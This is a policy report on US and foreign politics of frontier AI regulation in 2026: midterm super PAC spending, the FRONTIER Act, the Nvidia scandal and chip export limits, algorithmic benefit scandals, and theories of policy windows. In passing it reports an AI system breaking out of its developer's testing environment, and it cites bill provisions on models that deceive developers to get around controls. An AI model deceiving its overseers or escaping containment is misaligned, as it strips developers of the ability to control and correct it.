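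Rules for frontier models should avoid some of the triggers. The danger that a model escapes its developer's control is a new technical problem without a long history as a Republican or Democratic cause. But the rules require binding duties and more expert staff in government, and the survey found wide partisan gaps on both.

### Campaign money

Two networks of political funds tried to influence the November 2026 congressional elections. Both used super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First supports stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.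 Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not go to elections.

Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of those candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, so the group's higher success rate doesn't show that it had more influence.

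The two networks fought hardest over one Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who had written the state's law on frontier AI, was running for the House. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. Bores lost in June. But the victory cost Leading the Future money. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and the fund's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

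As in Bores's race, most of the networks' money went to contests between members of the same party. Sledge calculates from official records that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Each network also supported both Republicans and Democrats. Public First backed the Republican Celeste Maloy in Utah, for example, and Leading the Future had a separate arm for Democrats.

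The donors' personal giving was more partisan. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mainly to Republicans. Many Democrats responded by campaigning against the technology industry. If that continues, voters may come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, even though half of Republican voters share the concern.

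Campaign spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, but he later supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, called for federal safeguards after he won.

### Divisions inside the parties

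Republicans disagree about whether states should regulate AI. In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, proposed a bill that would have required large frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. In 2025, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill.

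Democrats disagree about how much to concede to get a federal law. When Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published their draft Great American AI Act in June 2026, two other Democrats supported it. But the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix reports. One of them, Ted Lieu, had led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

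### The FRONTIER Act

The safety part of that draft became the FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. They had spent seven weeks revising the text, partly to reduce its effect on state laws, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer:

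- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it releases it, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents. These include theft of the model and cases where it deceives its developer to get around controls.
- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both counted over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and have an independent auditor check its compliance every year.
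- If revenue exceeds $5 billion and development spending reaches $10 billion, the company must also give a government-licensed verification organisation access to its records at any time. The verifier judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a verifier finds that such a risk is imminent, it must inform the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, and could renew the order only with new evidence. Companies could challenge an order in court, and violating one could cost up to $10 million a day.

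Several of these provisions would matter when power changes hands. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure. That would make a sudden ban like the one in June 2026 harder to repeat, though officials might still cite other grounds. State attorneys general could seek the bill's ordinary fines, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government. But an under secretary of commerce, whom the commerce secretary appoints, would write the rules and license the verifiers. That official could also raise the thresholds for coverage, and a hostile administration might use this power to exempt most companies.

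The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It was aimed at frontier safety laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Companies would accept binding federal duties and in return would have one set of rules. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

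After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan revised the bill. Her outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer would have to obey both the federal law and any stricter state law. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version also expands incident reporting and requires disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

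In the state study's terms, the policy tool has become harder and bipartisan agreement has weakened. But the July bill was already much stricter than anything in that study, with audits, large fines and a power to suspend models. Three Republicans sponsored it, so they were evidently willing to regulate frontier developers. The remaining dispute is over how strict the rules should be and whether the states may go further.

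### Does polarisation stop Congress from legislating?

Political scientists have tried to measure how much polarisation reduces lawmaking. Sarah Binder, of the Brookings Institution and George Washington University, counts the important issues of each two-year Congress, using *New York Times* editorials as a guide, and calculates the share on which no law passed. In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014) she found that this share had risen over half a century and at times reached three-quarters. Polarisation is one cause she has identified, and another is disagreement between the House and the Senate, which produces deadlock even when one party controls both.

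In *The Policy Effects of Political Polarization* (2007), the Princeton political scientist Nolan McCarty finds that, since the Second World War, the ten least polarised Congresses passed almost 16 significant laws each, and the ten most polarised slightly more than 10. The difference is about a third, and the usual effect may be larger, because the second group includes the Congress that legislated heavily after the attacks of September 2001. Polarisation therefore seriously hinders major legislation but doesn't block it entirely. *The Limits of Party* (2020), by James Curry and Frances Lee, reports that most laws that pass still attract substantial support from the minority party.

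Recent votes on data centres, which train and run AI models, are similarly mixed. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would have state regulators consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it in a 57 to 43 vote, three short of the 60 it needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Almost every House Democrat had supported the bill.

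In November the Senate passed a broader bill on permits for energy projects by 62 votes to 33. Common Dreams' *Will House Democrats Fight BAAJA, the Permitting Reform Bill* reports that 15 members of the Democratic caucus joined 47 Republicans in voting for it. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who helped design the bill, said it would make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, while environmental groups said it would weaken protections for water and wildlife. House Democrats were split. A bill can therefore pass the Senate by dividing one party, if it offers something to enough members of both. However, these bills concerned electricity and construction, and imposed no safety duties on AI developers.

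Polarisation does not explain most of the delay in regulating frontier AI so far. Republicans stopped Fiefia's bill in Utah. Committee procedure and bargaining over state law have held up the FRONTIER Act, which has not had a floor vote on which the parties could divide. Britain's promised AI bill did not appear even though the governing party had a large majority and faced no filibuster.

Polarisation will probably matter more from January 2027, when Democrats control Congress and a Republican president can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring still found support in both parties for compulsory safety rules for frontier developers. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation has two Democratic chairs, one Republican chair and more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. But the filibuster makes it easier to block a bill than to pass one. After the election, Leading the Future's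 spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded advocates of regulation that they would need 60 Senate votes to pass a bill, while his organisation needs only 41 to block one.

### Can advocates make the divide worse?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks campaigners can harden party lines by trying too visibly to please whoever is in power. After Trump's victory in 2024, many organisations that had worked with Biden's officials began to describe their proposals as ways to beat China or secure American supremacy. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht accepts that some sincerely sympathised with Republican aims. He argues that the others' change was easy to see through, and that they lost their standing as neutral experts as a result.

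Leicht expects the damage to continue after the next change of government. To convince Republicans, an organisation has to make commitments that put Democrats off. If it succeeds, Democrats have a reason to undo its policies once they return to power, as Trump undid Biden's. If it fails, which he considers more likely, Republicans ignore the proposal and Democrats reject it because it sounds Republican. Language meant to appeal to Republicans can also serve other purposes. Leicht notes that the Trump administration talked about winning the AI race when it dropped Biden's last chip export rule in 2025, a step that most frontier AI policy specialists opposed.

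Leicht argues that later administrations will matter even if advanced AI arrives before power changes hands, because governments will still have to decide how people use such systems and what happens to jobs. He concedes that his argument is much weaker for anyone who expects AI to improve itself so quickly that later policy makes no difference. In the same essay, he warned that Republicans might well lose the midterm elections, and they did.

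Leicht offers little systematic evidence that changing the message backfires, and the Idaho case is evidence that it can work. Supporters of that bill switched their argument from racial bias to transparency while the legislature was considering it, and won every vote. The switch was credible, however, because Chaney was a Republican speaking to other Republicans and because he changed the bill along with the argument. This fits Leicht's view that real changes to a proposal achieve more than new slogans. But those changes also removed the bill's requirement to show that the software was unbiased.

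Advocates can also let politicians who already hold different views do the persuading. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), each of the six sponsors gives reasons for supporting the same text, without having to borrow the other party's language. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it spared start-ups from federal red tape. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step.

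## Does scandal prevent regulation or prompt it?

In November 2026, while the two main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were drifting apart, a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia united Republicans and Democrats on another part of AI policy, chip exports to China. Other scandals have distracted governments and driven leaders from office. A scandal's effect on regulation depends largely on whom it discredits.

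A scandal about the government takes up officials' time and weakens the leaders who would have to push a policy through. If the regulated industry is at fault, its lobbyists lose credibility, and lawmakers may pass rules that the industry had blocked. When a technology has already hurt people, supporters of regulation can point to victims and documents where they previously had only predictions.

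### When the government is at fault

Political scientists disagree about how much a scandal weakens a president. *Influencing from Impaired Administrations* (Meinke and Anderson, 2001) found that White House scandals affected how members of the House of Representatives voted in key votes, the ones that the publisher Congressional Quarterly considered most important. *Presidential-Legislative Relations and Presidential Scandal* (2009) repeated the analysis for the Senate with slight changes and also found an effect, but found that party mattered more than scandal.

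In *The Institutional Effects of Executive Scandals*, Rottinghaus examined scandals involving presidents, governors and their staff, families and nominees between 1972 and 2012. He found no significant effect on key votes or on Congress's overall support for the president, although Republican presidents lost some support in their own party. Scandals had a larger effect on how presidents governed: presidents sent Congress fewer requests, vetoed less and made less use of most of the powers they can use alone. Governors, by contrast, issued more orders.

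For AI, the finding about unilateral powers may matter more than the one about votes, because most American policy on frontier models has come from executive orders. A president who avoids such orders after a scandal would be slower both to create oversight and to dismantle it. The finding is an average over several presidents, and Trump may not fit it.

Rottinghaus also found that scandals lead to more hearings and make each party in the legislature more united, which adds to polarisation. Using a dataset of more than 3,500 investigative hearings from 1953 to 2006, Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, writing for LSE (2014), report that investigations lower the president's approval rating. Twenty extra days of hearings in a month lowered it by about 2.5 percentage points. In a survey experiment, accusations also did more damage when people heard that they came from a congressional committee.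 Democrats will be able to hold such hearings from January 2027 even if Trump vetoes their AI bills. But committees have limited time, and investigations leave less of it for legislation.

Official misconduct does not always become a scandal. *Scandal Potential* (Nyhan, 2015) used the *Washington Post*'s coverage from 1977 to 2008 to identify when mainstream news began to treat a controversy about the president or his administration as a scandal. This happened more often when voters of the opposing party disliked the president, probably because their politicians then had more reason to press accusations. It happened less often when there was a lot of other news. To test whether the competing news was the cause, Nyhan looked at disasters and tragedies, which fill newspapers whether or not a president has done anything wrong. By the same logic, the press might hardly notice that officials had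 ignored a dangerous test result if the story broke in the week of a hurricane.

Scandals also seem to damage politicians less than they once did. Rottinghaus (2023), in *Do Scandals Matter?*, found that politicians generally survived them more often in the polarised era, though White House officials under Trump did not. Rottinghaus (2025), in *Scandal*, attributes the trend partly to voters who accept misconduct in their own party. Scandals can still weaken individual legislators. *The Legislative Consequences of Congressional Scandals* finds that House members from 1989 to 2012 who were involved in a scandal became less effective at passing laws, sometimes for years. That could set back AI legislation, which depends on a few members who know the subject well.

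Scandal can also be a convenient explanation for delays that have other causes, as with the AI bill that Keir Starmer's government had still not introduced when he lost office.

### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run frontier models, and for years it was the most effective opponent of limits on selling them to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the company still could not sell to China.

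On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a businesswoman, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang (no relation). She had been an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips. China has denied the allegations about her, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). On 8 November Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair, but he later testified that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information.

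Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November as the board was reportedly preparing to remove him, and the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, and they voted unanimously to do so on 22 November. Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) reports the board's explanation that government officials had given it information showing that his return posed no security risk. But WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump as saying that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do".

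The affair also drew attention to chip sales the government had approved. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records from the Commerce Department. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, internet companies that the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Unlike smuggling, the approved sales would have been legal under the administration's policy.

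House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. He told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

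CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that senators voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear at a public hearing on 17 December. Lutnick has agreed to come and says he has nothing to hide. His department contains CAISI, so the inquiry may take up the time of officials responsible for testing frontier models.

### Export limits in the defence bill

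On the day of the Senate hearing, the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, agreed to put three export bills into the annual defence act. His was the last approval that the sponsors needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bills would do the following:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.
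- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips. Companies would need US permission to service restricted machines already there, a softer rule than the ban in an earlier draft.

In early December negotiators expected to release the final defence package within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, but Congress had passed a defence act every year for half a century. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* reports that the White House has signalled support for some of the measures.

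These bills predate the scandal. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that lawmakers were already trying to add three export measures to the defence act. Nvidia's opposition, however, has weakened. A year earlier, Congress had considered the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Nvidia led the lobbying against it, the White House backed the company, and negotiators took it out of the 2025 defence act. In 2026 Nvidia made concessions. An industry group that included the company had said that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that the company signalled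 openness to export limits.

This is good evidence that a discredited opponent helps legislation pass, but the Republicans' election defeat was another difference between the two years. They lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, five days after the first report about Alice Huang. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out that the loss gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms while they still controlled the bill. The scandal's effect cannot be separated from the election's.

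A disgraced opponent may also have been right. As The Business Times notes, the strongest case against the limits is that they would give the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market where it could improve its chips. Jensen Huang's private life has no bearing on that argument. If Congress passes the limits mainly because their chief critic has lost credibility, a later administration may revive the argument and try to reverse them.

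Putting the limits in a statute would make that harder, since the Commerce Department now decides on chip exports without needing Congress's approval. But if the 18-month minimum in the AI Overwatch Act began around New Year 2027, it could end in mid-2028, before Trump leaves office.

### Chips and China, or frontier AI?

Most of the new attention from the affair has gone to chips and China. The Senate hearing was about export controls, and its Democratic leader, Elizabeth Warren, separated these from other AI rules. In Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, she says she will fight in the next Congress to rein in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence". She adds that Americans oppose arming China's military with American AI, whatever they think of regulation in general. This separation helps the export bills because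 a Republican can vote for them without accepting any obligations for AI developers at home.

The Commerce Department's new rule shows the same focus. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it requires licences for exports of advanced chips to data centres anywhere that rent a certain amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. It also extends licensing to several countries in Southeast Asia, with exceptions for some American-linked buyers. But the same rule removes a Biden-era export control on the weights of advanced AI models. Little changed in practice, because the administration had already said it would not enforce that control, but officials formally gave up a legal power over models while tightening their hold on chips. The rule was not simply a reaction to the scandal, because Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could hurt its business.

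In November, Trahan kept revising the FRONTIER Act, and Democrats included AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents in their oversight plans. So far the scandal has advanced chip policy and has not clearly slowed frontier regulation.

Chip controls can also help a regulator indirectly. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, so a government that knows where exported chips are has some idea of who abroad could build one. But it would learn nothing from the chips' locations about whether American developers' models are dangerous.

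### Two scandals over government algorithms

The Dutch and Australian governments both harmed large numbers of their own citizens with automated systems for policing benefits.

The Netherlands pays parents childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 its tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose applications for closer checks, and applicants without Dutch nationality could receive higher scores. Officials then treated small errors, such as a missing signature, as grounds to reclaim a whole year's benefit. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The model was only one cause, since wrongful demands had begun before 2013 and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019.

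In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the next month, two months before a scheduled election. His party came first, and he formed another government.

The Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022, using its existing powers under privacy law. New oversight followed more slowly. In December 2022 the government opened a public register of algorithms, which agencies at first had no legal duty to use. In January 2023 it set up a unit within the authority to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, with a budget of €1 million that was to reach €3.6 million by 2026. The unit outlasted the fall of Rutte's last cabinet in 2023 and the arrival of a coalition led by different parties in 2024. It mainly brings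 regulators together and publishes reports on risks, and it can't ban an algorithm.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. The scheme would record A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing, and calculate a debt the person did not owe. Recipients then had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

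The scheme began as a pilot in 2015. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it started refunds. A later settlement covered about 433,000 people and unlawful debts of at least A$1.76 billion. Scott Morrison, who had taken the plan to cabinet as social services minister, was by then prime minister. He lost the 2022 election for many reasons besides Robodebt, and the new Labor government set up the royal commission it had promised. The commission's 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

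The Administrative Review Council, which had published advice on automated decisions in 2004, was one of the bodies that might have caught the error. The Australian government stopped funding it in 2015, the year the pilot began. Parliament revived the council in 2024 on the commission's recommendation. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but by late 2025 the government had only consulted on a legal framework for such decisions.

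Large-scale harm does not always bring down politicians. In Michigan, a computer system for unemployment benefits wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Lawsuits and a change in state law followed, but no governor lost office over it. Comparisons that start from famous scandals leave out such cases and so overstate the political effect of proving harm.

### What carries over to frontier AI

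The Dutch and Australian governments were responsible for the harm, so they could stop it by ending their own programmes. To stop harm from a private developer's model, a government first needs legal authority, and the developer may be in another country. The inquiries could demand official letters and legal advice, but an inquiry into a company may be unable to get its internal test results unless a law already requires the company to keep and report them.

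The Dutch inquiry reported seven years after the tax authority introduced its model, and Australia's royal commission reported eight years after the first pilot. Such a delay would matter more for frontier AI because it would cover many generations of models. After a catastrophic accident, it might be clear without a long inquiry that people had been hurt, but the cause could still be hard to establish, especially if several companies' systems were involved. The benefit scandals are a closer guide to harm that builds up slowly, as when a widely used model gives bad advice to people who never learn that others received it too.

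The political consequences of the scandals were a poor guide to reform in both countries. The Netherlands created new oversight under the same prime minister who had resigned, while Australia changed its government and still left a central recommendation unfinished. Nearly all of the reforms concerned decisions by public agencies, where the harm had occurred. A scandal involving an AI developer would probably likewise produce rules about that particular failure. The first penalties and judgments in both countries relied on laws that predated the scandals, but Britain has no comparable law on the safety of frontier models.

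## What opens a chance to regulate, and how long does it last?

The Dutch and Australian governments took years to create new oversight after their benefit scandals, but other shocks have produced laws within months. In political science, a policy window is a limited period in which a government can adopt a policy that was politically impossible before. People in AI policy also speak of a closing window in a technical sense, meaning that governments may at some point lose the ability to restrain AI development even if they want to. Politics opens and closes policy windows, while the technical window depends mostly on chips, algorithms and the models companies have already built.

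### Four theories of political windows

The term "policy window" comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published his theory in 1984. He divided policymaking into three "streams" that run mostly independently (Schiff, 2023, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*). In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem for government, often because of a disaster, a statistic or the failure of an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions and revise them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable. The politics stream consists of the public mood, interest group activity and who holds office. A window opens when the three streams come together, usually with the help of "policy entrepreneurs", advocates who present their solution as the answer to a current problem.

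Kingdon expected windows to be short. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarizes him as saying that a window closes when the problem seems fixed, when people decide that nothing will happen, when the crisis passes or a key person leaves, or when no single solution emerges. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone can use them. Kingdon did not say how many months a window lasts, but in his account, how long it is useful depends on how much work specialists have done before it opens.

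Schiff analysed 63 AI strategy documents that the US government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Many mentioned ethics, but few made specific proposals about it, and the events and statistics they cited were mostly about economic growth and foreign competition. If an AI disaster had happened in those years, officials would have had few finished proposals to take up.

Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which open windows for regulation. These events are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) explains that organised groups try to expand or contain the issue afterwards, and that the result varies with the kind of event and with who already works on the subject. Birkland's work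 therefore predicts no standard duration for a window. Attention lasts longer where an organised group has a reason to keep pressing the issue.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained the long periods between windows. Most of the time, a small circle of officials, legislators and companies manages an issue, and everyone else leaves it to them. When outsiders begin to see the issue differently and take it to other committees, courts or states, the circle loses control and policy changes in a burst. A new circle then forms around the new rules. Their theory predicts a short window followed by a wait that may last decades.

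Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes how public attention to a problem rises and fades in five stages, whose length varies by issue. At first only experts know about the problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and believes it can be solved quickly. People next realise what a solution would cost, gradually lose interest, and move on to something else. Downs thought that institutions founded during the enthusiastic stage usually outlive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested his idea and found that organisational activity in government peaks when public concern is greatest or immediately afterwards. So governments do respond to alarm, but mostly before the public has thought much about the costs.

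### How quickly laws have followed disasters

American drug regulation offers two well-documented cases. In 1933 the Department of Agriculture wrote a bill to replace a weak law from 1906. Cavers, one of the drafters, describes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* how drug makers, apple growers and publishers who depended on advertising fought it for the next five years.

In September 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company had checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and smell. "Elixir Sulfanilamide" killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). Selling an untested drug was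 legal, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

Doctors reported the first deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October 1937, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new law eight and a half months later, on 25 June 1938. A draft had been before Congress for more than four years, but it did not require companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The bill's sponsors added that requirement, which now seemed the most important, only after the deaths. Cavers thought the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier versions.

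In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin write that scholars commonly see regulation as following tragedy. In the usual story, a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry pushes politicians to act. Cavers's account fits this story only partly. He recalled that the bill never attracted wide public attention, and that the *New York Times* seemed to have mentioned it on the front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He also thought some new law had been likely all along. The deaths probably sped it up, but their clearest effect was on its contents. Even then, the opponents kept much of their strength. Five months after the deaths, Congress left control of drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, as many drug makers wanted, and the apple growers won a new way to challenge the FDA's rules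 in court.

The second case began with hearings in 1959. Senator Estes Kefauver thought that patients paid too much for drugs and that advertisements misled them, and his bill dealt with prices and marketing, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, was causing severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. A German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, announced in November 1961 that he suspected the drug, and by March 1962 many countries had banned it. Kefauver alerted the American press in July because his bill was losing momentum, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Congress passed a revised version unanimously on 2 October, and President John F. Kennedy signed it eight days later.

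In the revision, FDA staff drafted provisions to prevent another thalidomide, and Congress removed most of the measures on price competition, as *Orphans in the Market* notes. The law also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* objects that thalidomide worked well enough and that the problem was its safety, which the 1938 law already let the FDA judge. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had used that law to keep thalidomide off the American market. Tantibanchachai reports that new drug approvals fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 in the decade after, though other causes may have contributed. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the testing rules of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and argues that they locked drug development into inefficient methods.

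Britain reacted to the same drug much more slowly. Officials were already debating reform in private but had no bill before Parliament. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* reports that the Medicines Act did not pass until 1968 and took effect in 1971. From 1964, companies submitted new drugs to a committee with no legal powers, and this arrangement may have made legislation seem less urgent.

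| Shock | Time until a law | Was a draft ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, United States, 1937 | 8½ months | Yes, but without a safety check on new drugs |
| Thalidomide, United States, 1961–62 | Almost 11 months after Lenz's warning, about 3 after the American publicity | Yes, but mainly on prices and marketing |
| Thalidomide, Britain, 1961 | About 7 years, and almost 10 until it took effect | No, though officials were discussing reform |
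| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, United States, 1989 | 17 months | Yes; Congress had been deadlocked for 14 years |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, United States, 1979 | No major new safety law | The president's latest nuclear bill was meant to speed up licensing |

When American legislators already had a draft, they passed a law between three and seventeen months after the first wide publicity. The window might have stayed open longer, but both drug laws passed shortly before Congress adjourned, three days before in 1938 and eleven days before in 1962. Either bill would have lapsed if Congress had adjourned without passing it. The FRONTIER Act will also lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it, whatever the public then thinks about AI.

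### Shocks that led to little

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the country, but nobody could see the damage. According to the bookseller Woodslane's summary of Birkland, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill on the Alaskan coast was highly visible and broke the deadlock in Congress, whereas the "intangible effects" of the nuclear accident had less concrete results because opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. A presidential inquiry recommended replacing the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator, but Congress kept the commission. The commission did tighten its rules on operator training and emergency planning. It could do so largely because it already had the legal power, and a regulator with such broad authority depends less on brief political opportunities.

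Even very visible harm does not always lead to regulation. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a bipartisan bill to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was clear and a solution was ready, but the politics stream was missing. An AI bill could fail the same way after a disaster if the parties had already taken fixed positions.

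As with the benefit scandals, the well-known cases make shocks look more effective than they are. Researchers who want to explain a law look back for the event that prompted it, and have less reason to write about a shock that changed nothing.

One way around this is to start from the disasters. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared the floods, storms and other natural hazards that 85 countries suffered in 2007–2011 with changes in their disaster policies by 2011–2015. They measured the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses against each country's long-term average. None of these measures was generally associated with better policy, and the weak relationship that did appear was slightly negative. Countries also differed widely after similar experiences. Chile and Japan are both rich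 and had both suffered unusually deadly disasters, but Chile reported a large improvement and Japan reported almost none.

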